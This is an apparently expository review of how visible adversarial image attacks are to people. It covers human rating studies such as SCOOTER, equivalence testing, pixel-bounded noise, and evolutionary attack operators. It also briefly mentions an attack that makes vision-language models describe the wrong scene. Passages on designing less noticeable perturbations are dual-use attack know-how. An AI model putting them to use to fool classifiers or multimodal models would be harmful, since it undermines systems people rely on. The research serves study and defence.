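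Using more metrics helps when they have different faults. A no-reference score can detect flaws that full-reference scores miss. In *WARP*, for example, one watermarking method had moderate PSNR and SSIM but the lowest score of all on a learned no-reference metric. But several of the nine metrics use pretrained networks and may fail together, and none of them takes screen size into account. Dai and colleagues also tuned their own method for each attack, choosing the setting with the best stealth scores on the same 1,000 pictures they used to report results. They acknowledge that none of the metrics matches human perception and call studies with people the natural next step. Fazlija and colleagues had already compared 15 full-reference metrics with people's ratings and found that none followed the ratings across all six attacks they tested.

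## What people saw when they were tested

Fazlija and colleagues used SCOOTER to test the no-suspicion claim with 346 people and six published attacks. They had surveyed earlier papers and found that many never examined how the altered pictures look, while others relied only on automatic metrics. Several teams had asked people, but they usually omitted a safeguard such as attention checks or a calculation of how many viewers they needed.

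All six attacks are "unrestricted", meaning they set no limit (ε) on how much a pixel value may change. They make changes that should look plausible, such as recolouring a wall, instead of adding faint noise. Researchers can't cite a small ε as a reason nobody would notice these changes, so they have to ask viewers.

### The attacks and the viewers

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of a picture but not its brightness, and makes up to 1,000 tries per picture. NCF, short for Natural Color Fool, divides the picture into regions and recolours them using a library of realistic colours. cAdv also works region by region, but it adjusts the colour hints it gives to a picture-colouring network so that the result misleads the classifier.

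The other three use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. DiffAttack changes the model's compressed version of the picture, under constraints that preserve the layout. AdvPP draws samples that are likely both to fool the classifier and to keep the original's meaning. ACA starts from the original and searches the pictures that a diffusion model can produce for one that the classifier mislabels.

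The classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on adversarial images to make it harder to fool. A public ranking listed it as the most robust ResNet-50 against changes of up to 4/255. The researchers chose it so that faint noise would not be enough to fool it. They ran each attack, untargeted, on 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network had labelled correctly, and showed viewers only the altered versions that fooled it.

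The viewers came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and used desktop or laptop computers. Each person saw 50 pictures altered by a single attack and 50 originals, mostly of different scenes, one at a time and in random order. They rated each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"), taking about six to eight seconds per picture.

Several checks screened out unreliable participants. They first had to read five colour-vision test images correctly. They then read an explanation of common image edits, which warned that the real photographs were old and might have odd colours. Next, they had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these edits by hand with an online photo editor so that the practice would not train people to spot a particular attack. During the main task, the researchers checked attention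 with three badly corrupted pictures and three containing written instructions. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 passed. The colour-vision test alone removed 17, although everyone had reported normal colour vision. Many of the 17 never chose the answer "I don't see a digit", which suggests carelessness more than poor eyesight.

### Testing for sameness

Most studies test for a difference between two groups. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups are the same. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a difference. A larger one does not count as evidence that the groups are the same, because the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect a difference.

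In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and assume that the true difference lies outside it unless the data show otherwise. Fazlija and colleagues used the standard two one-sided tests, with a margin of 0.2 rating points in either direction. One test must rule out that originals score more than 0.2 above altered pictures, and the other that they score more than 0.2 below. The researchers may call the two sets equivalent only if both p-values are under 0.05. Because each person saw a different random selection, the calculation also allows for differences between viewers and between pictures.

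Suppose a small study finds that originals score 0.3 higher on average, with a standard error of 0.25 (the typical size of the error in such an estimate). The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.23, and a careless author could report that viewers saw no significant difference. But the true gap could easily be as large as 0.8, so the equivalence test correctly fails. Suppose a much larger study then finds a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. The ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.046, which is significant. The equivalence test also passes, with p-values of 0.023 and nearly zero, because the data show that the gap is real but smaller than the margin.

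The result then depends on the margin, which Fazlija and colleagues derived from the first three experiments. For each attack, they drew random groups of 50 participants 50 million times and recorded how the average rating of the originals varied. In the experiment with the widest spread, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or roughly 0.2 either side of the middle. The margin therefore reflects how much groups of viewers differ in rating unaltered photographs, which is a sensible basis but doesn't measure what a viewer can notice. An average can also hide a minority of visibly altered pictures. If viewers rated nine altered pictures in ten exactly like originals and the tenth two points lower, the overall gap would be only 0.2.

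### What the ratings showed

No attack came close to passing:

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, originals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
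| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin of 0.2. The p-value for ruling out a gap above 0.2 was 1.000 for all six attacks. A p-value that high requires overwhelming evidence of a larger gap, so people did rate the originals as more real by well over 0.2. A failed equivalence test alone wouldn't prove that people see a difference, since a study that is too small would also fail.

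AdvPP's average of −0.52 lies halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", so individual viewers must have taken quite a few of its pictures for real. People who saw AdvPP's output also doubted the originals more, rating them 0.59 on average, while people who saw NCF's output gave the same collection of photographs 1.03. Viewers took over eight seconds per picture when judging AdvPP or ACA, against about six for the three colour attacks. People evidently judge each picture partly by comparison with the others they see, so a rating of −1 in one experiment doesn't mean quite the same as in another. This matters when comparing SemAdv with ACA, because SemAdv's altered pictures have the better average but ACA has the smaller gap between altered pictures and originals.

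The researchers expected the diffusion attacks to beat the colour attacks, and on the whole they did. But people rated the altered pictures from SemAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, above those from every other attack except AdvPP. SemAdv tends to leave a subtle greyish tint, while cAdv adds distinct patches of colour and NCF often recolours the whole scene. DiffAttack smooths textures unrealistically and damages written text. AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds. ACA in effect produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, so a viewer comparing the two would see the difference at once.

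In Fazlija and colleagues' results, attacks that fooled the classifier more often also tended to make pictures look more altered to people. NCF fooled the classifier most often and got the lowest ratings, while AdvPP fooled it least often and got the highest. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success against the classifier and how altered the pictures looked is about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success doesn't correlate with how hard a change is for people to notice. Six attacks are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support that conclusion.

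A seventh study tested the GA-DMI-FSA attack, from a family that won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks. The attack builds its pictures on several substitute networks and stops at the smallest change that fools a held-out set of those networks. Only 108 of its 2,966 pictures fooled the hardened classifier. Fifty people rated these −0.52 on average and the originals 0.49. The gap of 1.01 is the smallest of the seven studies, but it is still five times the margin.

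### Whether software could replace the viewers

Fazlija and colleagues used human ratings of thousands of pictures to check whether any automatic metric could predict them. For each attack, they ranked the altered pictures by average human rating and correlated that ranking with the ranking from each of 15 full-reference metrics, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. The best overall was TOPIQ, a learned metric that compares features from a neural network. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA, 0.13 for NCF, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. No metric exceeded 0.17 for any of the last four attacks.

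The weakness may come partly from the human ratings. The 61 people in the NCF experiment gave 3,050 ratings of 1,839 altered pictures, an average of fewer than two per picture, and averages of so few ratings are noisy. SemAdv had almost nine ratings per picture, which may help explain its higher correlation. But AdvPP had about ten per picture and TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

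Metrics that compare whole sets of pictures did worse. One of them, the Fréchet distance (the formula behind FID, computed here with a newer network), was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP, where lower means closer to the originals. When the researchers combined eight metrics into one score, NCF came first and ACA last, nearly the reverse of the human order. However, the Fréchet distance tends to be larger for smaller sets, and NCF had about 2,700 successful pictures while AdvPP had about 240. NCF's low distance is therefore probably due partly to how often it fooled the classifier.

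The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, rate each picture separately on the same scale, with much the same instructions as the human viewers. It gave 96% of the originals a positive rating, meaning on the "real" side of the scale. It gave a negative rating to between 89% and 95% of the pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP's altered pictures was 0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

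A full run costs about $5 with GPT-4o and about £215 with people. The low cost makes the model useful for rejecting an attack early, since people are likely to notice pictures that it consistently flags. A good score from the model is much weaker evidence, because GPT-4o failed on the attack that people found hardest.

### What the SCOOTER result leaves open

SCOOTER showed viewers one picture at a time, so its experiments don't directly test whether people can tell an altered picture from the original when they see both side by side. This would matter only for an attack that passed SCOOTER's test, because people who can pick out altered pictures without the original should do at least as well when they can see it.

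The hardened classifier is a bigger limitation. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that NCF and cAdv left stronger marks in their pictures than in the papers that introduced those attacks. They suggest that those papers may have shown flattering samples, or that the hardened network required larger changes. If the second explanation is right, the attacks might look considerably better against an ordinary network.

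To check whether their choice of classifier drove the result, the researchers ran the altered pictures through four ordinary networks and counted how many each picture fooled. The count barely correlated with the human ratings (between −0.16 and 0.08, depending on the attack), which they take as a sign that the finding doesn't depend on one classifier. The inference is weak, because every picture in the comparison came from an attack on the hardened network. Pictures made to fool an ordinary network could look quite different, and nobody rated any. Repeating the study would have cost about $293 per attack in payments, plus the computing time.

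The experiments also provide little evidence about attacks that keep every pixel within a few steps of its original value. Spotting a recoloured lizard is a different task from spotting faint grain on one, so the poor results for recolouring don't predict the results for grain.

Finally, the viewers were more suspicious than someone scrolling past the same picture on a website would be. They knew that some pictures were altered, had just practised finding edits, and could earn a place on a leaderboard for correct answers. The sample was also young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, though ratings varied little between age groups and not enough to change the verdict. Screening viewers by their practice results probably had a small effect too. When the researchers added seven people who had found only four of the six edited pictures, the average rating for cAdv's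 altered pictures moved from −1.67 to −1.65.

### Noise with a limit on every pixel

The bird-photograph survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* tested the kind of change that SCOOTER left out. It used 224×224-pixel photographs from a pool of 1,000 covering 200 species, with ε set to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. People almost always missed the alteration at 1/255, but spotted it more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The researchers conclude that 8/255, a limit many papers use, may be too visible for an attack at that level to count as a true success. They consider the weaker attacks more dangerous because a human operator would have no warning that something was wrong.

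The paper describes its rates in words and shows the exact values, including the share of unaltered photographs that people flagged, only in a graph. The interpretation of "over 80%" depends on that share. If viewers flagged 10% of the unaltered photographs, the sensitivity index d′ would be about 2.1. If they flagged 40%, it would be about 1.1, and much of the apparent detection would come from a habit of answering "altered". The first case is more likely, because people rarely flagged photographs at 1/255 and had no reason to flag unaltered ones more often.

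*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* does report both rates. The attack, M-Attack-V2, targets vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and tries to make them describe the wrong scene. Viewers saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 altered and 25 clean, and labelled each one. The figures are averages over ten groups of viewers:

| Largest change per pixel value | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | d′ (calculated from the two rates) |
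|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

At 16/255, viewers who had been told to look for changes flagged 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the clean ones. The paper stresses the 58% they missed, but the viewers were cautious, so that figure makes the changes seem harder to see than they were. If asked to pick the altered picture from a pair, the same viewers would be right about 90% of the time under the bell-curve model behind d′, or about 70% if each viewer either saw the noise clearly or saw nothing at all. At 8/255, the two estimates are 73% and 61%. The d′ of 1.85 at 16/255 is rough, because 2% of 25 clean pictures is half a picture per person, and a slightly different false-alarm rate would shift it by several tenths.

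These results seem to clash with the bird survey, where people flagged over 80% of pictures at 8/255, compared with 27.4% in the M-Attack-V2 study. A difference in caution could explain the gap only if the bird-survey participants had also flagged nearly half of the unaltered photographs, which is unlikely given how rarely they flagged the faintest alterations. They probably saw the changes better. Four in five photographs in their set were altered, compared with half in the M-Attack-V2 study, and they could compare versions of the same scene. The perturbations also came from different attacks, and bird photographs often have smooth backgrounds where grain stands out.

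In the three-way test with altered faces, the result at 8/255 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, almost the same as for M-Attack-V2. The agreement may be partly luck, because the pictures and noise were different. Still, both results suggest that an attentive viewer can see noise at 8/255 some of the time, and that a viewer who can't compare versions of the same scene will miss much of it.

The scores from the same paper's picking task (32% for M-Attack-V2 and 84% for AnyAttack, the most conspicuous) are only relative. The researchers told participants that half of the 40 pictures were altered, but all of them were, ten from each of four attacks. Everyone had to choose exactly 20, so the four scores must average 50%. A low score shows that an attack's pictures looked cleaner than the others in the set, and replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised the other three scores.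 The set included no originals, so the task doesn't show how close 32% is to the rate for a clean picture.

Other recent work also found that people are suspicious of clean pictures. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts face-swapping programs. Each participant rated 25 original faces and 25 altered by each of three attacks. The researchers arranged the pictures so that differences in photo quality would not favour any attack. The bird survey, which repeated scenes, did not control for this in the same way. Untouched originals got a 4 or 5, the ratings for conspicuous changes, 7.4% of the time, so an attack whose pictures got those ratings 8% of the time would be doing about as well as possible.

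### Altered and original on the same screen

Few studies in this area show people an altered picture beside its original. The clearest recent example is *IAP*, whose attack changes only one patch of the picture, placed where people are unlikely to notice it. In its test, 28 people viewed 20 pairs, each an altered picture and its original. Half of the pairs used the *IAP* attack and half used a comparison attack called MPGD. All 28 people had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial images, so they knew better than most viewers what to look for. They identified the altered picture in 94.5% of the MPGD pairs and 4.2% of the *IAP* pairs.

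The 4.2% rate can't be compared with the 50% that guessing gives in a forced choice, because participants could also answer that both pictures looked clean or that both looked altered. Someone who faintly suspected the left-hand picture could choose "both clean" and would be counted as having missed the change.

The number of wrong choices would help show whether participants saw the patch or guessed. With 28 people judging ten pairs each, 4.2% is about 12 correct choices out of 280. About 12 wrong choices would mean that participants were guessing whenever they picked a picture, while almost none would mean that some of them saw the patch. They were at least looking, since they found the patches in the MPGD pairs almost every time.

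The result is strong evidence that knowledgeable viewers can miss a small, well-placed change even with the original beside it. It is much weaker evidence about noise spread over a whole picture, which usually covers some smooth areas, such as sky, as well as textured ones. The noise avoids the smooth areas only if the attack's designer builds in that restriction.

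## Mutation operators and the marks they leave

An evolutionary attack can only keep or discard the candidates that its mutation operators produce, so the operators determine which pictures it can reach, how far one mutation moves a picture, and what shape the change has. An operator that may change only one pixel of a 32×32 picture, to any colour, can reach 1,024 × 256³ pictures, about 17 billion, and none of them has faint grain all over it. An operator that moves random values up or down by 1 can eventually reach every picture, but if it acts once per generation, it needs at least 50 generations to move a value by 50. Larger steps take fewer generations but leave larger marks.

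The size of a change doesn't determine its shape. An operator that changes 1,000 values by 8 each can leave a solid square, stripes or scattered grain.

### One generation of the 2020 algorithm

Chitic and colleagues used two mutation operators and one crossover operator in their 2020 attack on VGG-16. The population of 160 images consists of an elite of ten, a middle class of 70 and a bottom half of 80. In each generation, the program replaces the bottom half with mutated copies of the rest and mutates half of the middle class, so about 115 of the 160 images change. The elite stays unchanged, so a bad mutation never removes the best images.

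The first mutation operator changes individual pixels. It draws the number of pixels from a power law, a distribution in which small numbers are common and large ones are rare but not negligible. It then picks that many pixels at random and changes their values by +1 or −1. The paper doesn't give the exponent of the power law. If it were 2, about 61% of draws would change a single pixel, and roughly one draw in 180 would change 100 or more. The small draws refine a nearly finished image, and the rare large ones keep the search from getting stuck near its starting point.

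The other mutation operator brightens or darkens a circle of random position and radius. It multiplies the intensities inside the circle by a factor drawn from a bell curve centred on 1, whose standard deviation shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1 over the generations. About two-thirds of the factors fall within one standard deviation of 1, so a mid-grey value of 128 typically ends up between 51 and 205 at the start and between 115 and 141 at the end. Even at the end, a typical circle changes a mid-grey pixel's value about 13 times as much as the pixel operator does.

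Crossover comes last and swaps a random rectangle between two candidates, excluding the elite. It creates no new pixel values, but it can combine useful changes from separate candidates. The subject of the picture stays in place because both parents descend from the same original. If only one parent has a darkened circle, though, the swap can leave a straight edge through it.

### What the algorithm did to VGG-16

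The network labelled 93.56% of its validation pictures correctly. Chitic and colleagues picked one random test picture from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tried to get it classified as each of the other nine. They ran all 90 attacks twice, once using L2 to measure similarity and once using SSIM. Every attack reached a probability of 0.95 for the target class after 5 to 124 generations. The program submits 160 pictures per generation, so an attack took between 800 and about 20,000 queries. A generation took about 0.03 seconds with L2 and 0.15 seconds with SSIM, so even the longest attack lasted well under a minute.

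The number of generations depended a good deal on the original image. The attack took five generations to get the airplane picture classified as a bird, and about 120 to do the same with the deer picture. The airplane may have been an easy case, since VGG-16 gave it a probability of only 0.69 for airplane before any attack when the team reused the picture in a later study. The flat scenario, in which all ten classes must end up with probabilities near 0.1, took longer, between 142 and 552 generations.

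The change looked like noise spread almost evenly over the picture. The most common change to a value was zero, and most pixels moved by less than 10 out of 255. Chitic and colleagues suspect that this noise affects how the network processes texture, because they saw no shapes of the target class in it. The flat runs also hint at this. As the algorithm flattened the dog picture, the probability of cat rose first, at around generation 20, followed by horse at around generation 80. The probabilities of classes that resemble a dog in texture seem to rise first, although cats and horses resemble dogs in other ways too.

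The operators must have contributed unequally. With L2, the dog picture took 34 generations to be classified as a "horse", and the pixel operator moves a value by at most one step per generation, in a random direction. To shift a value by 10, it would have to hit the same pixel many times and mostly push it the same way. A single circle with a factor of 1.1 raises a value of 100 by 10. The circles therefore probably produced many of the larger changes, yet Chitic and colleagues describe even noise and mention no discs, perhaps because overlapping circles and swapped rectangles broke one another up. Their results don't show how much each mutation operator contributed, because they didn't run either one alone.

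Replacing L2 with SSIM made almost no difference to the noise. For the dog-to-horse attack, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two versions' distributions of pixel changes averaged about 0.015 over six runs, where zero means identical distributions. SSIM penalises noise less in textured areas, which should lead the search to favour them, but the operators scatter their changes without regard to content, and selection can only choose among the images they produce. The researchers concluded that an attack would benefit from SSIM only if its mutations affected SSIM and L2 differently.

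### Dots, stripes and squares

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's row, its column, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack uses differential evolution, which makes a new candidate by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates, here half, to a third. The new candidate replaces its parent only if it scores better. The search uses a population of 400 candidates, no crossover and at most 100 generations.

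The attack has no limit on the new colour. On CIFAR-10, it changed each colour channel by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255, depending on the network. Changing all three channels of one pixel by 145 gives an L2 distance of about 251, the same as changing every value in a 32×32 picture by four or five steps. Su and colleagues argue that changing as few pixels as possible is a direct way to hide an attack, which amounts to treating L0 as a measure of visibility.

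The attack's best-known success rates, 64% to 73% untargeted, come from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle that includes rotated, blurred and corrupted copies of pictures. The rates also include pictures that the networks had already mislabelled. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, using only pictures that the networks had labelled correctly, the rates were 23% to 35% untargeted and 4% to 6% targeted. On ImageNet pictures, the attack fooled AlexNet, an older network, 16% of the time.

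Su and colleagues also measured how much of the success came from selection. On the Kaggle pictures, they changed random pixels to random colours, with the same number of attempts but no evolution. This fooled the three networks 50%, 42% and 16% of the time, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% with evolution. For the first two networks, more than half of the success therefore came from being allowed to make such a large change. Only VGG-16 seemed to require a search for the right pixel.

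Researchers at Delft University of Technology let the number of pixels vary. In *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023) store each candidate as a list of changes, each with a position and a new colour. One of three operators acts on the list, with equal probability:

- The add operator inserts a change at a random position, and sometimes a second or third. It starts from the pixel's own colour and adds random noise to each channel.
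- The delete operator removes one change, provided that the list has at least two.
- The change operator recalculates the colours with the formula R₁ + 0.8 · (R₂ − Y), where R₁, R₂ and Y are the colours of the same pixel in three other candidates.

If the change operator works as described, it will turn many of the pixels it changes black. When one of the three other candidates hasn't altered a pixel, the program uses black in place of that candidate's colour, so that the formula doesn't simply restore the original. If none of the three has altered it, the formula gives black plus 0.8 times the difference between black and black, which is black. This should happen often early in the search, because a 224×224 picture has 50,176 pixels and each list is short. The black dots might disappear in dark fur but not in a bright sky.

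This attack changed an average of 67 pixels per photograph when tested against VGG16 on 50 ImageNet photographs, or 54 when it also tried to keep the number of changed pixels low. The comparison method, BMI-FGSM, estimates gradients and makes many tiny changes. It succeeded on only 11 of the photographs and altered 8,872 pixels on average. But Bartlett and colleagues limited it to 20 candidates and 400 generations, and it normally needs a larger population and thousands of iterations. They judged their own changes subtle by looking at the pictures and didn't report how much each colour changed.

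QuEry Attack, from *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* by Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), alters large areas by a limited amount. The first population is copies of the original covered in vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of a stripe shifted up or down by the full limit ε. The mutation operator then adds squares, each initially covering 10% of the picture, or about 71 pixels wide on a 224×224 input. The area halves after 40 queries, again after 200, and so on. Crossover lays out the pixels of two parents row by row and swaps everything between two random points, which exchanges a horizontal band.

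The square operator adds or subtracts 2ε across a whole square in each channel, then clips the total change to between −ε and +ε. Whatever the change was before, it ends up at exactly +ε or −ε, so each square becomes one of eight flat tints. Lapid and colleagues noticed that most of their pictures lay at the edge of the permitted range, and they added an L2 penalty to favour pictures closer to the original. The penalty can do little, because neither the stripes nor the squares ever move a value partway to the limit.

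At an ε of 24/255, the median attack on ImageNet succeeded on its first query, so the stripes alone were enough. At 6/255, the median was between 77 and 276 queries, depending on the network. With 70 candidates per generation, the highest of these medians amounts to about four generations, when the squares were still about 35 pixels wide. Many of the finished pictures therefore contain stripes and a few broad tinted blocks. The researchers describe their examples as barely distinguishable to the human eye, but they did not test this with viewers. Regular stripes may well be easier to spot than random grain with the same ε.

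| Attack | Input | Pixels changed | Size of change per value | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chitic and colleagues (2020 version) | 32×32 | Many, spread evenly | Mostly under 10 | Fine noise |
| Su and colleagues | 32×32 | 1 of 1,024 | 123 to 145 on average | One dot |
| Bartlett and colleagues (without the pixel count) | 224×224 | 67 of 50,176 on average | Not reported | Scattered dots |
| Lapid and colleagues | 32×32 and larger | Nearly all | Exactly ε (tested at 6 to 24) | Stripes and tinted squares |

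### Mutating a code instead of the pixels

Some attacks change the input to an image generator instead of editing pixels directly. The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short list of random numbers into a picture resembling those it was trained on. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolve that list, which has 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. The mutation operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the normal spread of the numbers themselves. A single mutation can therefore change the pose, background and colours of the whole picture at once. It leaves no dots or grain, because every candidate is an ordinary output of the generator.

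The headline success rates, 35% for digits and 75% for objects, are shares of all the pictures the search produced, so they can't be compared with rates that count how many originals an attack altered successfully. This attack has no original, so the claim that people can't tell the two pictures apart side by side doesn't apply. Its pictures can only be judged on whether people give them the intended label and whether they look suspicious.

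Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the generated pictures were of high quality and that people could classify them correctly, but they don't describe showing them to anyone, and the digit experiments alone produced 1.5 million pictures. Whether people checked the pictures matters because a picture counts as an attack when the classifier's answer differs from the class that the generator was told to draw. A "3" drawn so badly that it looks like a 9 would therefore count as an attack if the classifier correctly answered 9. In more than 70% of the most confident attacks on the digit 3, the classifier answered 9. The ten examples printed in the paper look like threes, but they are too few to show how common the bad drawings are.

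The researchers also ran a local search with the same mutation operator, which improves one candidate at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. It found 22% fewer attacks on digits and 27% fewer on objects, so a simple search achieved a large part of the result, as in the random one-pixel test.

### Evolution with nothing to resemble

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement that an image resemble an original. Their fitness function is the probability that the network assigns to a class. The search starts from random images instead of copies of a photograph, so the operators and the network alone determine the resulting images.

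The experiments encoded pictures in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value is a number that mutates independently, with a probability that starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. In the indirect encoding, a small network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Mutations alter the network's connections, weights and functions, so one mutation can change the entire picture in a coordinated way. For example, a sine function in the network produces a repeating pattern.

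The direct encoding produced images that looked like television static. The indirect encoding produced regular patterns, some with features of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Both fooled a network that reads handwritten digits, with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations. Against AlexNet on ImageNet, the indirect encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, while the direct encoding reached 21.59% after 20,000, but its images still reached at least 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 classes.

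This is the clearest evidence here that operators shape the result, because Nguyen and colleagues changed how the pictures vary but kept the network and the goal the same. It also shows how much the 2020 attack on CIFAR-10 depends on starting from copies of a photograph. When evolution starts from static, nothing in the search pushes the image to look like a frog.

### Do more kinds of operator make the change harder to see?

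Chitic and colleagues (2020) suggested using different mutations to make their pictures almost indistinguishable from the originals. This is reasonable, because a search with more kinds of mutation has more ways to raise the target probability, and one of them may need a smaller change. An operator that undoes changes could also remove noise that no longer helps. But each added operator can leave its own mark, such as a disc or a straight seam, and selection removes these marks only if the fitness function penalises them.

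Researchers could settle the matter with an ablation, switching off one operator at a time while keeping the originals, fitness function, number of queries and target probability the same, and then asking people which pictures look altered. The 2020 paper reports no such test, and neither do Bartlett and colleagues, Lapid and colleagues, or Nesmachnow and Toutouh. Some of them compared versions of an operator while designing their attacks. Lapid and colleagues, for example, chose two-point over one-point crossover because it performed better, but they give no figures and don't mention visibility.

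Chitic and colleagues came closest to a controlled test in their follow-up study. They kept the mutation and crossover operators but replaced their selection scheme with a classic one, which updates only about 32 of the 160 candidates in each generation. Their own scheme needed 8% to 25% fewer generations. The pixel changes from the two schemes had almost the same distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergences were between 0.0002 and 0.005, so close to zero that they show the noise barely differs, although Chitic and colleagues interpret them as showing a significant difference. The divergences don't measure where in the picture each change falls, so the two schemes could still have altered different pixels. Within that limit, the comparison suggests that the operators determine how large the changes are, and that selection mostly affects how quickly the search finishes.

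The same study can also be compared, more roughly, with the 2020 version, since both used the same ten originals and a target probability of 0.95. In the follow-up, the pixel operator changes one colour channel at a time by up to 3, and crossover swaps rectangles in a single channel. Its summary doesn't mention circles but refers to earlier papers for the details, so it may still use them. The attack became far slower. The horse picture needed an average of 25 generations across its nine targets in 2020 (with L2) and 290 in the follow-up. For the deer picture, the averages were 64 and 2,793, and some of the later runs reached the limit of 7,000 generations without succeeding.

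If Chitic and colleagues are right that the 2020 pictures look noisier than their originals and the later ones do not, the attack with the simpler set of operators left less visible marks, the opposite of what the idea predicts. This is weak evidence, because the team also changed the weights in the fitness function and no independent viewers compared the two sets. But it is consistent with how much the operators change pixel values, since one circle can change hundreds of pixels by more than 10, while the later pixel operator never changes a value by more than 3 at once.

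Both versions of the TU Delft attack can delete changes, but only one has a fitness function that also penalizes altered pixels. That version ended with 54 altered pixels instead of 67, but needed 90 generations on average instead of 32. An operator that can delete changes therefore helps more when the fitness function rewards altering fewer pixels.

### Operators that follow texture, edges or colour

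The pixel attacks described so far all change pixels without regard to what the picture shows. An attacker could do better using only the original picture, with no extra access to the classifier. The simplest rule would be to pick pixels with probability proportional to the local standard deviation, which measures how much the values around each pixel vary. If half of a photograph is sky with a standard deviation of 2 and the other half is gravel with a standard deviation of 30, about 94% of the changes would fall on the gravel, where visual masking hides them.

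The drawback is that the classifier may be sensitive to changes in the sky, which the search would rarely try. The changes on the gravel would also have to be larger. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues use, the effect on the classifier grows with the number of changed values times the size of the change. Confining the changes to half of the picture would therefore require changes about twice as large for the same effect, assuming both halves matter equally to the classifier. Gravel can probably hide noise twice as strong, but a picture with only a small textured area would need even larger changes, which might be visible.

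The local standard deviation is high at a sharp edge, such as a roofline against the sky, so the simple rule would place many changes there, and some would land on the plain sky beside it. A better rule would require variation in several directions around a pixel, which would allow changes in gravel but not along a clean roofline.

A mutation operator could also hide its changes by altering colour while keeping brightness nearly constant. People see fine differences in brightness better than fine differences in colour, which is why JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution. By a standard formula, brightness is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. Raising red by 2 and lowering green by 1 leaves brightness almost unchanged, whereas raising all three by 1 raises it by 1. The single-channel operator in the follow-up study never makes such a balanced change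 in one step, and a change of 3 in green shifts brightness about five times as much as the same change in blue.

The balanced changes would also have to vary from pixel to pixel. An operator that pushed every pixel in a region towards red would tint the region instead of adding grain, even if the brightness stayed balanced, and SCOOTER's viewers readily noticed recoloured regions.

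## Does a larger classifier input let the change shrink?

If the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues is right, a smaller change to each input value should fool a classifier with a larger input, and people should find that change harder to see. This holds only if the classifier becomes more sensitive overall as its input grows.

### Why sensitivity should grow with input size

In the linear model, the total shift in the output is ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the n weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) points out that m is smaller when n is larger. Before training, software sets the weights at random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. The total shift is therefore proportional to ε√n. Going from 32×32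 to 224×224 multiplies n by 49 and the shift by seven, so ε can be one seventh as large for the same effect. If m stayed the same, ε could be 1/49 as large.

They prove that the same rule holds for networks with many layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof covers networks with their initial random weights, but not those with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNet-50. To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks of nearly identical structure at each size. The sum of the gradient's absolute values over all inputs still grew with √n, and the networks became easier to fool. The attack could change each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one step.

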